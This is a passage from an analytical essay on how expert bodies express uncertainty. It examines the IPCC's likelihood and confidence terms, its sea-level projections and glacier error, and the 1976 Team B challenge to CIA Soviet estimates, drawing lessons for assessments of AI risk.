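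Experts often depart from the definitions too. In 2018, Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues surveyed people working on the IPCC's sixth assessment and its special reports. They asked what range of probability each combination of terms conveyed, and counted an answer as correct if it fell within the IPCC's range. For "likely", 50% of answers were correct when the term was paired with "high confidence" and 18% when it was paired with "medium confidence". For "very unlikely", the figures were 42% and 20%.

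This was a strict test, since an answer of 0–12% for "very unlikely" counted as wrong. Still, 29% of the experts who identified with a single discipline got none of the eight questions right. Experts who identified with several disciplines did better. Kause and colleagues also found that 81% of physical scientists always or very frequently followed the guidance on confidence, compared with about half of social scientists and engineers, but only 16 physical scientists answered. The researchers themselves made two mistakes, giving the range for "exceptionally unlikely" as 0–10% and illustrating "very likely" with 66–100%.

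One expert objected that the scale is poorly suited to some questions and asked how likely it is that "mainstream neoclassic economics is right about things". Similar questions arise in AI assessments when economists disagree about how labour markets work. A probability for wages in 2030 may depend mostly on which theory the author accepts, and readers cannot tell this from a likelihood term.

*Uncertainty* (2022), a chapter on the IPCC's methods, notes that IPCC authors have used the terms more over time. The 2007 summaries for policymakers had about four per page, and the summaries of two 2019 special reports, on land and on the oceans and ice, had about eleven. However, confidence terms made up 94% of the total in one of the 2019 summaries and more than 98% in the other, so probabilities had almost disappeared from the part that governments read.

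In interviews, people who worked on the two reports said the terms were used unevenly because they had little time, many of their subjects lacked numerical evidence, and some chapter teams added the terms only after drafting the text. Authors tended to leave low-confidence findings out of the summaries, partly because space was short and partly because governments could ask why they were being told about things scientists did not know. An AI assessment that did the same might leave out the risks that most need a careful statement of uncertainty.

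### The confusion between confidence and likelihood

The authors also disagreed about how the two scales fit together. Some thought "very likely" and "very high confidence" express about the same degree of belief, the first in numbers and the second in words. Most of those interviewed saw a likelihood term as the result of a model or statistical analysis, and a confidence term as a judgment about whether to trust that result.

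When probabilities are small, a model's estimate can differ greatly from one that allows for the model being wrong. Suppose a model puts the chance of a disaster at 0.01%. The authors think there is a 5% chance that the model is wrong, in which case they would put the chance of disaster at 10%. Their overall probability is then 0.95 × 0.01% + 0.05 × 10%, or about 0.5%, which is about fifty times the model's figure. A government should plan for the 0.5%, but a likelihood term might refer to either number.

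Mastrandrea and colleagues tried to prevent this confusion by telling authors not to interpret confidence as a probability. They also say that a finding with a likelihood term should normally have high confidence already, and that authors need not mention confidence if it is high or very high.

The IPCC corrected a sentence in its sixth assessment that implied too much confidence in an estimate of climate sensitivity, the eventual warming if carbon dioxide in the air doubles. The original sentence gave a "very likely" range of 2°C to 5°C without a confidence term, which implies high confidence under the guidance. The corrected sentence gives high confidence for the lower end of the range and only medium confidence for the upper end. Readers of the original would have put too much trust in the upper limit, which matters most for severe outcomes.

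Even the corrected version is hard to turn into a number. "Very likely" leaves up to a 10% chance that the value is outside the range. If half of that chance is for warming above 5°C, the probability of such warming is up to 5%, but "medium confidence" means that this figure could be wrong by an unknown amount in either direction. Kause and colleagues found that experts gave wider probability ranges, closer to 50%, when they saw "medium confidence". This goes against the guidance, but it is sensible if the likelihood term comes from a model that its users only partly trust.

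One proposed solution is to link confidence to the width of the probability range. Authors could have low confidence that a probability is between 2% and 4% and high confidence that it is between 0.5% and 15%. Readers would then know what the confidence term applied to.

### The bottom of the scale

"Exceptionally unlikely" means a probability of 0 to 1%, so it covers both a one-in-a-hundred chance and a one-in-a-million chance. For an event that would kill a million people, the first probability gives 10,000 expected deaths and the second gives one.

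AI forecasts often fall in this range. The tournament forecasts that Saeri and colleagues cite, from 0.01% to 0.35%, would all be "exceptionally unlikely" despite a 35-fold difference. The Delphi panel's figures for dangerous capabilities, 21.5% without new safeguards and 12% with them, would both be "unlikely", which would hide the expected benefit of the safeguards.

Defenders of the guidance can reply that it does not require authors to rely on the terms. Mastrandrea and colleagues encourage authors to give numerical estimates of low-probability, high-impact outcomes where possible, and to describe the outcomes where it is not. The sixth assessment also includes a category of "low-likelihood, high impact outcomes", which the IPCC defines to include events whose probability is "low or not well known". The category draws attention to severe possibilities, but it combines two situations that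 AI assessors need to separate. In the first, experts agree that an event has a low probability, such as one in a thousand, and in the second, they have no agreed estimate of its probability.

### Calls for change and the seventh assessment

Budescu recommends printing a numerical range beside every term, removing the overlaps and moving the boundaries closer to ordinary usage. Authors could narrow a range when the evidence allowed, for example to "likely (65%–75%)". Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, developed such boundaries from readers' usage. In Australian and British samples, about 40% of readers' interpretations agreed with the new boundaries, compared with 26% for the IPCC's. Part of that gain is almost automatic, because the new ranges for the extreme terms are wider, so they take in more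 answers but tell readers less.

Dhami and Mandel, in *Communicating uncertainty using words and numbers*, doubt that redefining words is enough, since a word with a range attached is still imprecise. Other critics are more concerned with how authors choose the terms. *Operationalising the IPCC uncertainty guidance for climate policy evaluation* proposes basing confidence terms on systematic reviews of evidence, because these terms often rest on expert judgment that nobody else could replicate.

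IPCC authors disagreed about whether the reader studies justified a change. Shreekant Gupta, who coordinated a chapter on risk and uncertainty, told Verma, Howgego and Padma of SciDev.Net that the IPCC "would do well to consider the study carefully". N. H. Ravindranath, who helped draft a summary for policymakers, saw no need for a change, saying that officials from 195 countries had understood the terms and none had seriously objected. But people who misread "very unlikely" as 30% don't know they are wrong, so they have no reason to object.

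The IPCC used the 2010 guidance for its fifth and sixth assessments. It reports that it agreed on the outlines of the seventh in February 2025, but it does not appear to have published new guidance on uncertainty. In late 2025, Juanchich and colleagues still described the existing terms as those the IPCC prescribes.

### The terms in US intelligence reports

US intelligence agencies use many of the same words with different meanings. Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets their standards for analysis, defines seven levels of likelihood:

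| Level | IPCC | Directive 203 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest term | 99–100% ("virtually certain") | 95–99% ("almost certain") |
| Very likely | 90–100% | 80–95% |
| Likely | 66–100% | 55–80% |
| Roughly even | 33–66% | 45–55% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | 20–45% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | 5–20% |
| Lowest term | 0–1% ("exceptionally unlikely") | 1–5% ("almost no chance") |

The directive's ranges meet but do not overlap, so each probability has one term. An intelligence analyst would call a 15% chance "very unlikely", while an IPCC author would call it "unlikely". The analyst would call a 40% chance "unlikely", while the IPCC author would call it "about as likely as not". The directive also tells analysts not to put a confidence level and a likelihood term in the same sentence, which avoids some of the confusion caused by the IPCC's terms.

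Its scale is even less useful for rare disasters, because it stops at 1%. Scientific advisers and security officials both read reports on AI risk, so some readers will apply the wrong definitions to any verbal scale unless the report includes the numbers.

### What a scale can and cannot do

A likelihood scale lets readers check a panel's claims. If a panel calls 100 events "very unlikely" and 30 of them happen, the panel underestimated how likely they were.

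Defined terms also give critics something specific to challenge. When governments approved the summary of the sixth assessment's physical science report in 2021, Germany asked why the authors called it "virtually certain", rather than a fact, that land would keep warming more than the ocean. The authors explained that natural variability could be large in the near term. But *Uncertainty* also describes Saudi Arabia repeatedly using questions about the terms to slow the meeting and cast doubt on findings. An adversarial review would need rules requiring objectors to give evidence for a different probability.

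A likelihood scale can hide errors in the underlying probabilities. Suppose one panel gives each of 100 claims a 12% chance and another gives each a 30% chance, and 12 come true. The first panel was perfectly calibrated and the second panel's estimates were far too high, but both would have written "unlikely". A review that moved the second panel from 30% to 12% would have made its estimates much more accurate without changing the wording of its report. To find out whether a review helps, assessors would have to record the probabilities before and after it.

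Readers can't tell from a term how the team chose it. "Unlikely" might be the team's best estimate or the strongest word that everyone would accept.

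## Does the IPCC's search for consensus understate severe outcomes?

Critics of the IPCC have argued since at least 2007 that wording everyone can accept tends to understate the worst outcomes. The IPCC's record gives some support for this on sea level but little on global temperature, where its projections have been about right. One of its best-known errors was an exaggeration rather than an understatement.

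### How a draft becomes an IPCC report

In its procedures, the IPCC (2013) sets out these steps:

1. Lead authors write a first draft, and experts comment on it, normally for eight weeks.
2. The authors revise the draft, and experts and governments comment for at least eight weeks. Each government sends a single set of comments.
3. The authors prepare a final draft, and governments send written comments on the summary for policymakers.
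4. Government delegates approve the summary line by line and accept the chapters as a whole.

Each chapter has two to four Review Editors, who cannot have written or reviewed it. They make sure the authors consider every substantive comment and that the text reflects "genuine controversies". If scientists still disagree about something significant, an annex should describe the difference. Lead authors must also record scientifically valid views that "cannot be reconciled with a consensus view".

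These rules give minority views strong formal protection, but the lead authors decide which dissenting views are valid and remain responsible for the text. A Review Editor can insist that they consider an objection, but not that they accept it. The number of comments makes it difficult even to consider each objection properly. According to UCAR, a US consortium for atmospheric research, more than 650 experts reviewed the 2007 report on physical science, and the authors received over 30,000 written comments, or about 200 for each of the 152 lead authors.

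The IPCC now publishes reviewers' comments and the authors' replies. In the *Expert and Government Review Comments* on the 2013 sea-level chapter, one reviewer complains of "several glaring problems" that had already been pointed out in the first round, but could do little except raise them again.

A minority view can also disappear when authors condense long chapters into a short summary, or when delegates go through the summary sentence by sentence. In 2021, Saudi Arabia objected to the word "unequivocally" in the headline statement on human influence. According to *Uncertainty*, delegates compromised by referring to the warming of the "atmosphere, ocean, and land" instead of the "climate system". Delegates cannot change the scientific findings this way, because the summary has to be consistent with the chapters. The IPCC (2021) also allows later changes to the chapters only where they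 are needed for consistency with the summary. A view dropped from the summary can therefore survive in a chapter, where fewer policymakers will see it.

Governments have a stronger right to dissent than scientists, who have no right to a signed footnote when they disagree. Under the governing principles of the IPCC (2013), delegates who cannot reach consensus on a report can ask the IPCC to record their differing views. *Aspiring to consensus* (Skea, 2025) gives the example of a 2007 footnote stating that Austria "could not agree" with a sentence about nuclear power.

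Some text also does not receive full review. Skea, who chairs the IPCC, quotes a US complaint that authors had substantially revised parts of the 2018 report on 1.5°C of warming after the second draft, in some cases using new literature that reviewers had not seen.

In October 2025, governments again failed to agree on a timetable for the IPCC's seventh assessment. Many wanted the main reports in time for a 2028 stocktake of progress under the Paris Agreement, while others wanted more time for governments to review them (Templeton, Botchwey and Davenport, 2025, *Summary of the 63rd Session of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*).

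### The 2007 sea-level projections

Ice sheets raise sea level when their surfaces melt and when their ice flows into the ocean. By 2007, scientists could calculate the melting reasonably well, but some of the ice was moving much faster than their models predicted. After a large section of Antarctica's Larsen B ice shelf disintegrated in early 2002, the glaciers behind it sped up. The models reproduced neither the collapse nor the speed-up. The West Antarctic ice sheet alone holds enough ice to raise sea level by about 5 metres.

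Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues, in *Climate change prediction*, describe four options that the IPCC authors had:

- use the existing ice-sheet models and warn readers about their limits
- publish several rough estimates and discuss how credible each one was
- present their figures as a probable lower bound
- leave future changes in ice flow out of the projections

The authors chose to calculate the effects of warmer water expanding and of glaciers and ice-sheet surfaces melting, and to assume that ice would keep flowing at about its recent rate.

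The IPCC's 2007 *Summary for Policymakers* projects a sea-level rise of 0.18 to 0.59 metres by the 2090s, compared with 1980–1999. These figures appear in a column headed "model-based range excluding future rapid dynamical changes in ice flow". The summary adds that the upper figures would increase by 0.1 to 0.2 metres if ice flow grew in line with temperature, which would take the maximum to about 0.8 metres. The IPCC could not exclude larger values, but said it knew too little to give a likelihood, a best estimate or an upper bound.

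*The Limits of Consensus* (Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues, 2007) argued that the IPCC's emphasis on consensus draws attention to expected outcomes, whose numbers then become fixed in policymakers' minds. In passages quoted in Grist's *Climate change the limits of consensus*, the paper points out that the upper limit for sea level rise was lower in the 2007 report than in the 2001 report, even though new observations had shown that the models were unreliable. The 2001 summary gave a figure for West Antarctica, but the 2007 summary did not mention West Antarctica by name.

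Part of this criticism is weaker than it looks, because the lower limit came partly from a change of method. The IPCC explained in a footnote that its 2001 ranges would have been similar if it had treated the uncertainties in the same way.

Solomon, Alley and colleagues (2008), in *A closer look at the IPCC report*, accused the critics of making misleading statements and pointed to the summary's written caveats. Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues (2008), in *Response*, answered that people often ignore such caveats and that public discussion frequently cited the 59-centimetre maximum without any. The summary did disclose the omission, as Solomon and colleagues said. But many readers misjudge the IPCC's likelihood terms even with the numbers printed beside them, so a caveat on another page was unlikely to change how they read a number in a table.

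Oppenheimer told Peck (2007), in *Climate Scientist Questions Consensus Process*, that people seeking consensus tend to leave out the points they disagree on, where the largest changes may lie. He proposed asking small groups of experts for probabilities. In their own 2007 article, he and his co-authors also suggested short special reports, "perhaps even by competing teams of experts". Using competing teams comes close to adversarial review, although the teams would not necessarily have to answer each other.

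### How the next two assessments treated the upper end

The projected ranges rose in 2013 and changed less in 2021:

| Report | Low emissions | Highest emissions | Faster ice loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 0.18–0.38 m | 0.26–0.59 m | Could add 0.1–0.2 m or more, with no upper bound given |
| 2013 | 0.28–0.61 m | 0.53–0.98 m | Antarctic collapse could add up to "several tenths of a metre" |
| 2021 | 0.32–0.62 m | 0.63–1.01 m | A total rise approaching 2 m could not be ruled out |

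For the highest emissions, the 2007 and 2013 ranges for sea-level rise barely overlap. The 2007 range covered 90% of model results, according to the IPCC (2007), so a reader could have taken it for a nearly complete account of what might happen. Part of the difference arises because the 2007 figures are for the 2090s and the 2013 figures are for 2100. UCAR projects that sea level will rise by 8 to 16 millimetres a year late in the century, so the five years from the middle of the 2090s to 2100 would add only 4 to 8 centimetres.

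The increase doesn't prove that the 2007 authors held back. Yale Climate Connections' *IPCC's New Estimates for Increased Sea-Level Rise* (2013) attributes it to including faster ice flow and to better modelling of melting and seawater expansion. The emissions scenarios also changed. Some of the increase came from research that the 2007 authors did not have, although Brysse and colleagues report that those authors had seen some of the new methods and results before publication.

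In 2013 the IPCC called its ranges for sea-level rise "likely", which leaves up to a one-in-three chance that the true value is outside them. If that chance is split evenly above and below, the probability of a rise of more than 0.98 metres, the top of the range for the highest emissions, is up to about 17%. The IPCC wrote that only a collapse of parts of the Antarctic ice sheet could push the rise substantially above the range. It had "medium confidence" that this would add no more than several tenths of a metre this century.

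Critics had wanted higher figures for sea-level rise, but later research at first supported the IPCC's 2013 range. Clark and colleagues (2015) found that new ice-sheet projections fell largely within that range, which made a much larger rise less likely.

In 2021, the IPCC's sixth assessment described the most severe possibilities separately, as low-likelihood, high-impact outcomes. Its main ranges for sea-level rise covered only processes understood with at least medium confidence. A separate projection added less certain processes, such as the early break-up of ice shelves and the collapse of tall ice cliffs. The summary for policymakers stated, with low confidence, that a rise approaching 2 metres by 2100 could not be ruled out under very high emissions, and a dashed line on the main graph showed a path above the likely range.

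This device lets authors show policymakers an alarming figure without first agreeing on its probability. *Uncertainty* notes that a levee built for the middle projections would be very different from one built for the higher ones. But an engineer who knows only that 2 metres is possible cannot tell whether building higher is worth the money.

### Erring "on the side of least drama"

Brysse and colleagues argue that the problem extends beyond sea level and begins with scientists' values. Scientists prize restraint and objectivity, so they demand more evidence for dramatic conclusions than for unremarkable ones. They also fear false alarms more than missed dangers, which would explain why they tend to err toward understatement, since a general fear of being wrong would make them avoid high and low estimates alike.

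In one of their examples, NASA scientists warned in February 1992 that a major ozone hole could open over the Arctic that spring. A warmer winter than expected prevented it, and newspapers accused the agency of raising a false alarm. A NASA spokesman then said it would not put out another press release until it had "a complete story to tell". Jonathan Shanklin, who helped discover the Antarctic ozone hole, told the researchers that scientists' best guesses for many climate scenarios were worse than the ones the IPCC published.

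Brysse and colleagues draw their statistical evidence from comparisons of projections with later measurements. In 2001, the IPCC projected an average sea-level rise of less than 2 millimetres a year, but the actual rise from 1993 to 2006 was 3.3 millimetres a year. Arctic summer sea ice also shrank faster than the models predicted. Brysse and colleagues suggest that the bias toward understatement may be stronger in assessment groups than in scientists working alone, but present this as a question for further research.

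These comparisons contain fewer independent failures than they seem to. Most of them include sea level, and Brysse and colleagues acknowledge that two of the main studies use much of the same data. Several also cover only about 15 years, which is short enough for natural variation to hide or exaggerate a trend.

A writer on the climate scientists' blog RealClimate (2019) explains the same cases differently and suggests that scientists prefer quantities they can calculate to risks they can only describe. The ice-sheet decision fits both explanations, because the process the authors left out was both the most alarming and the hardest to model. The two explanations call for different reforms. If scientists are too timid, an assigned opponent could press them to publish what they already believe, but if they trust only what they can calculate, they need an accepted way to report risks they cannot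 model.

### Accurate projections and the Himalayan error

A general bias towards mild conclusions should also show up in temperature projections. According to the IPCC's 2007 summary, earlier IPCC reports projected 0.15°C to 0.3°C of warming per decade for 1990 to 2005, and the observed rate was about 0.2°C, in the lower half of that range. Brysse and colleagues describe a comparison by Roger Pielke Jr. in which the IPCC's first report overestimated warming, while its next three, taken together, were in line with observations. Sea level rose faster than two of the first three reports projected, but more slowly than the first report's median projection.

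Alexis Berg, a climate researcher at Harvard, also disputes the idea that scientists got global warming badly wrong. In Science Feedback's *New York Times op-ed claiming scientists underestimated climate change lacks supporting evidence*, Berg writes that scientists' projections have been broadly consistent since at least the 1980s.

The IPCC's error about Himalayan glaciers overstated the danger. In 2007, its working group on the effects of climate change wrote that the glaciers were very likely to disappear by 2035 if warming continued at its current rate. In January 2010, the IPCC admitted that the estimates were "poorly substantiated" and that the authors had not properly applied its standards of evidence. The claim was in one paragraph of a 938-page volume, and governments do not review the chapters line by line.

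*An Open Letter from Scientists in the United States* (2010) defended the IPCC by contrasting a "handful of mis-statements" with hundreds of unchallenged statements. This is a fair answer to people who wanted to dismiss the whole report, but it is weaker evidence of accuracy, because some of the unchallenged statements may never have been checked.

The glacier claim was dramatic and badly supported, yet the IPCC published it despite scientific restraint. Brysse and colleagues draw mainly on the physical science working group, so authors in other fields may make different errors. Together, these cases support a narrower criticism than general timidity. The IPCC has done well where it had good models and long records, but it has sometimes left severe outcomes out of its main figures when experts could not agree on how to calculate them. Experts also lack an agreed way to calculate many of the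 gravest AI risks.

### The 2010 review and what the IPCC adopted

After the glacier error, the United Nations and the IPCC asked the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, to examine the IPCC's procedures. The council found that the authors had not adequately considered some of the review comments on the glacier passage. Reviewers had raised objections under the ordinary process, but no one had made the authors deal with them.

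The council recommended that lead authors document that they had considered a range of views, and that Review Editors use their full authority to ensure that the text reflected genuine controversies. It also proposed that Review Editors identify the most important objections soon after each review. Authors would have to answer those in detail but could reply briefly to the rest. This would have brought the IPCC much closer to structured adversarial review, although nobody would have had to look for objections reviewers had missed.

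The council wanted all three working groups to convey uncertainty by rating evidence and agreement, as the group on reducing emissions already did. It advised authors to give probabilities only for well-defined outcomes with enough evidence, and to explain how they reached their ratings.

The IPCC adopted much of this. Its rules now require authors and Review Editors to consider the range of scientific views, and its guidance on uncertainty includes the ratings of evidence and agreement as well as the likelihood terms. Skea also lists a conflict-of-interest policy and a procedure for correcting errors among the reforms.

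The IPCC's published rules do not require Review Editors to pick out the main objections for a detailed reply. The editors must submit a written report on the review, but authors can still face thousands of comments that are not formally ranked by importance. The IPCC (2011) also considered anonymous expert review, but its rules still call for the final draft to credit reviewers by name.

The error procedure is more demanding. If a chapter's authors deny an alleged error, they must explain why in writing. Two members of the IPCC's elected Bureau and at least one other expert then examine the passage. If these reviewers disagree with the authors, the IPCC chair appoints at least three experts who did not help write the chapter. When the authors admit an error but the correction is disputed, the chair can publish a "Contested Erratum" to explain that the issue is unresolved.

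But this procedure starts only after publication and covers only factual errors that the authors could have avoided at the time. Nobody may use it to pursue "a difference in opinion" with the authors. A critic could use it to challenge the date for the Himalayan glaciers, but not the decision to leave faster ice flow out of the sea-level range.

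## What happened when outsiders challenged the CIA's Soviet estimates in 1976?

The IPCC's rules give critics no formal way to dispute the authors' judgment once a report is out. In 1976, the US government let outsiders dispute one of its most important intelligence judgments, the official estimate of Soviet nuclear forces, while officials were still drafting it. Three panels received the secret data behind the estimate and looked for grounds to reach a different conclusion. This was a contrarian exercise, a review whose members are asked to argue against an official judgment. One panel, usually known as Team B, is now notorious for exaggerating the Soviet threat. Declassified documents support much of that reputation, although the estimates it attacked had real faults.

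### Why the president's advisers wanted a challenge

A National Intelligence Estimate is the US intelligence agencies' joint written judgment on a question. Until 1973, a small office drafted the estimates, pressed the agencies to agree on the text, and put any remaining dissent in footnotes. Pulcini's *Breaking the ONE* traces complaints about this system to the Johnson administration of the 1960s.

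Some of the complaints were justified. In 1964, the agencies saw no reason to believe that the Soviet Union wanted to match the United States in intercontinental missiles, according to Team B's *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976). By 1968, they expected the Soviets to soon take the lead.

In 1969, the agencies argued over whether a large Soviet missile, the SS-9, could carry several separately aimed warheads. The Defense Department said it could, which would have helped justify a US missile defence system. The office drafting the estimate disagreed but added compromise wording, and other agencies put dissents in footnotes. Pulcini recounts that Laurence Lynn of the National Security Council staff complained that the text was "a strenuous exercise in avoiding meaningful conclusions". William Colby, the Director of Central Intelligence, abolished the office in 1973 and made individual officers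 responsible for the estimates, partly to allow more dissent.

This did not satisfy the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of outsiders who monitored the agencies' work for the president. In August 1975, its chairman asked President Ford for a "competitive analysis". Colby, with the support of all the agency heads, suggested that the board first examine the estimate then in progress. The board found weaknesses in that one too, and in April 1976 it asked again for a competitive analysis. George Bush, who had by then replaced Colby, agreed. Ford was facing a challenge from the right of his party in an election year. Both Pulcini and Cahn, in *How We Got Oversold on Overkill*, see this as a reason the White House gave way. Cahn, a critic of Team B, was an arms-control official under Ford's successor, Jimmy Carter.

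### The three panels

One panel studied Soviet defences against low-flying aircraft, another the accuracy of Soviet missiles, and the third Soviet strategic policy and objectives. "Team B" normally means the third. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode* (1978) is the fullest public account of how the panels worked. Members of the advisory board helped choose all three panels. The panels and the agencies' analysts drafted their papers separately, with only occasional contact, and then met formally three times to argue over them.

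The general task was to find out whether the data would support conclusions different from the official ones. The objectives panel had a narrower task, which Team B describes as determining "whether a good case could be made" that Soviet aims were more ambitious, and so more threatening, than the estimates implied. If so, the panel was to explain what had gone wrong with the estimates. Nobody asked whether a good case could be made that Soviet aims were less threatening. The panel could succeed at its task without showing that the estimates were mistaken.

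The organisers chose the panel's members from analysts "known to take a more somber view" of the Soviet threat. Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, led the panel. Its members included Daniel Graham, a retired general who had already urged the administration to deal with the estimates' shortcomings, and its advisers included Paul Nitze, a well-known critic of the arms-control talks. The panel had twelve weeks, and some members had less. They admit in the report's introduction that this time "clearly was insufficient" and that the report has flaws as a result.

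### What Team B argued

Team B accused the agencies of "mirror-imaging", or assuming that Soviet leaders thought like American ones. Most Americans regarded nuclear war as mutual suicide, so analysts tended to assume that the Soviets built nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Pipes and the other members believed that Soviet history and military writings suggested the Soviets thought a country could fight and win a nuclear war. They also complained that because analysts assessed each weapons programme separately, the analysts could dismiss every one as minor and miss the combined effect.

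This criticism was reasonable. Analysts rarely stated their assumptions about Soviet motives, so readers could not easily challenge them. The agencies' own review of ten years of estimates, written by Robert Hewitt and two colleagues in February 1976, had also reached a similar conclusion. It found that the estimates of the mid and late 1960s had not conveyed how determined the Soviets were to build large forces capable of fighting a war. Raymond Garthoff's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities* reprints this review along with other declassified documents.

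Hewitt and his colleagues looked for errors in both directions. They found that the estimates had overstated how willing the Soviets were to build missile defences beyond Moscow, and apparently also how soon Soviet missiles would become accurate enough to threaten American missiles in their silos. Team B mentioned a few overestimates in passing but devoted its ten case studies to subjects it thought the agencies had "underestimated or treated too lightly".

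Team B also inferred Soviet motives in a way that left little room for contrary evidence, though its conclusions may have been correct. It took Soviet leaders at their word when they spoke aggressively to their own people, but assumed they were trying to influence foreign opinion when they said something milder to Westerners. It acknowledged that they had usually backed down from confrontations with the United States, but attributed this to military weakness and predicted that they would grow bolder as they grew stronger.

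Some of Team B's evidence was poor. To show that Soviet military thought was aggressive, it cited an eighteenth-century Russian manual whose title it translated as the "science of conquest". Cahn points out that the phrase means the "science of winning" or the "science of victory", which every army studies.

### The Backfire bomber

The agencies disagreed about the purpose of the Backfire, a new Soviet bomber. Some analysts thought it was for attacking Western Europe and China. Others thought it could also threaten the United States. If it could, it might belong under the limits negotiators were discussing.

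Team B made a fair point about the Backfire bomber's range. The CIA's latest figures suggested that the plane could fly only about 1,850 to 2,100 nautical miles and return without refuelling, but every Backfire seen so far had equipment for mid-air refuelling. The US Air Force also planned to use its own FB-111 bomber against Soviet targets, although the FB-111's range was shorter than even the lowest estimates for the Backfire.

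The panel then inferred Soviet intentions from the number of aircraft it expected. The Soviets had just over 20 Backfires at two operational bases, and Team B expected "perhaps 500 aircraft off the line by early 1984". The panel argued that these, together with another new Soviet plane, the Fencer, would be more than the Soviets needed for nearby targets, so they probably had distant targets in mind as well.

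The Soviets had 235 Backfires in 1984, according to Cahn, less than half the 500 forecast. The forecast was for aircraft built, while her figure is for aircraft that existed, but crashes could explain only a little of the difference. Much of the argument about intentions depended on this forecast. Team B had listed some of the evidence against its conclusion: the Soviets had few tanker aircraft, their crews had practised refuelling very little, and they flew fairly short missions from bases that were poorly placed for attacking the United States. But the panel gave more weight to the expected size of the future fleet.

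### The submarine detectors that nobody found

American missile submarines were hard to destroy because the Soviets could not find them in the open ocean. The 1975 estimate gave the Soviets little chance of solving this problem within ten years. Team B objected that the Soviets were spending heavily on research, including on ways to detect submarines without listening for them. Given that spending, Team B found it hard to explain why no such system was in service yet, and suggested that the Soviets might already have one that US intelligence had not noticed.

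This reasoning treats a lack of evidence for a secret system as support for its existence. Suppose analysts initially think there is a 20% chance that the Soviets have a secret system in use. If the system exists, the analysts have a 40% chance of finding signs of it, and if it doesn't, there is nothing to find. If they look and find nothing, the probability that it exists falls to (0.2 × 0.6) ÷ (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 1), or about 13%. If the Soviets could hide the system perfectly, the probability would stay at 20%. It could rise only if analysts were more likely to find nothing when a system existed than when it didn't, and Team B gave no reason to believe that.

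The spending was a good reason to start with a higher probability of Soviet success. Team B was also right that the chance was not zero, and it sensibly proposed a fuller review by neutral scientists. But it also called a ten-year forecast of no success "illogical", and that forecast held up well. In a CIA assessment from the early 1980s that Garthoff reprints, analysts still judged that Soviet forces could not locate submarines in the open ocean. Cahn cites a later study by the General Accounting Office, which audits government programmes for Congress, that found no sign that anyone would soon have such detection technology.

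Assessors of AI could easily make the same mistake about dangerous capabilities when developers keep their test results private.

### Other claims

Team B had a stronger case on Soviet military spending. New evidence had shown that the actual budget for 1970 was twice the US estimate, and the agencies had accepted that they had been making errors of this size for a decade or more. The panel inferred that the Soviets gave weapons almost absolute priority and that civilian needs were unlikely to constrain their nuclear forces in the foreseeable future. But the same evidence could have supported the opposite forecast, since an economy supporting twice the expected military spending might run into trouble sooner. In 1979 and 1980, the Soviet economy grew by little more than 1% a year, its worst two years since the Second World War, according to the early-1980s CIA assessment in Garthoff.

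The panel also saw no reason to doubt that Soviet civil defence would hold casualties in a nuclear war to "an acceptable level". CIA analysts later found that the Soviets had shelters for nearly all political leaders and most key workers, but for only about 10% of city residents.

On missile defence, Team B wrote that the magnitude of Soviet research into lasers and particle beams was "difficult to overestimate". George Keegan, an Air Force intelligence chief who briefed the panel, believed that one Soviet facility was testing beam weapons, but Cahn reports that the Soviets used the facility to test nuclear-powered rocket engines.

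### The CIA's own forecasts

Team B's central charge was that the agencies consistently underestimated the Soviet threat. In April 1989, CIA analysts compared the estimates' forecasts of long-range Soviet nuclear forces with what the Soviets had actually built. Their review, which Garthoff also reprints, found errors in both directions:

| Date of the estimates | What they forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
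| Early 1960s | Number of missiles | Much too high |
| Mid-1960s | Number of missiles | Much too low |
| 1970s | Number of missiles and bombers under treaty limits | Accurate |
| 1970–1977 | Number of nuclear weapons they carried | Actual number fell within the forecast range |
| 1974–1986 | Speed at which new missiles and bombers would replace old ones | Too high in every estimate |

The charge of underestimation was therefore correct for the mid-1960s but out of date by 1976. In 1975, the agencies forecast that the Soviets would replace over 90% of their missiles and bombers by 1985, but the Soviets replaced less than 60%. The advisory board had found weaknesses in this estimate and Team B considered it too reassuring, although it already overstated the threat on this measure.

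The agencies published high, moderate and low projections, but even the low ones had the Soviets modernising too fast, so the true figure fell outside the whole range in every estimate for more than a decade. This shows that the ranges were badly placed, although the estimates don't amount to a dozen independent failures because they were overlapping forecasts of the same weapons. The agencies also tended to expect individual weapons too early. Of the 17 systems whose arrival they had forecast since 1970, 10 entered service later than expected, 6 arrived on time and 1 arrived early.

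The CIA reviewers attributed part of the error to the lesson analysts had drawn from the 1960s. The analysts had missed the rapid Soviet build-up of that decade and then used its pace to predict later ones, but the Soviets never built so quickly again. By 1976, the analysts needed an opponent to argue that Soviet programmes would run late, cost too much and fail tests, but Team B pushed them towards higher estimates.

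Defenders of Team B could reply that the agencies still underestimated some things, such as the number of warheads on each submarine missile, which was about twice what analysts had forecast. The forecast for total warheads was about right in the mid-1970s only because analysts also expected new missiles to arrive too quickly, which offset the first error. Team B's main claim was also about Soviet intentions, which a count of weapons cannot settle. Team B cannot have caused the overestimates, since they began two years before it met. But the 1989 review undermines the claim that the agencies consistently leaned towards complacency.

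The reviewers recommended that the agencies publish a yearly evaluation of past forecasts and compare each new forecast with all those from the previous decade. They warned that small annual adjustments can hide a persistent error.

### The Senate's findings and the case for Team B

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence decided that outside review of the estimates was legitimate and that some criticisms, especially the technical ones, were valid. Its main complaint was that the objectives panel represented "only one segment of the spectrum of opinion", and it concluded that this had predetermined the outcome. The panel had also spent much of its effort on old estimates, although the organisers had agreed that it would produce alternatives to parts of the 1976 estimate.

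The committee also blamed the agencies, which sent fairly junior specialists to debate famous and articulate opponents. People treated the agencies as "doves", although their analysts held a wide range of views. Someone then leaked details, which appeared in the press garbled and one-sided. Senator Gary Hart went further in a separate statement, calling the exercise "little more than a camouflage" for an attempt to make the estimate bleaker. Hart pointed out that the participating agencies already had the right to dissent, and that the Defense Department had more people working on the 1976 estimate than either the CIA or the State Department.

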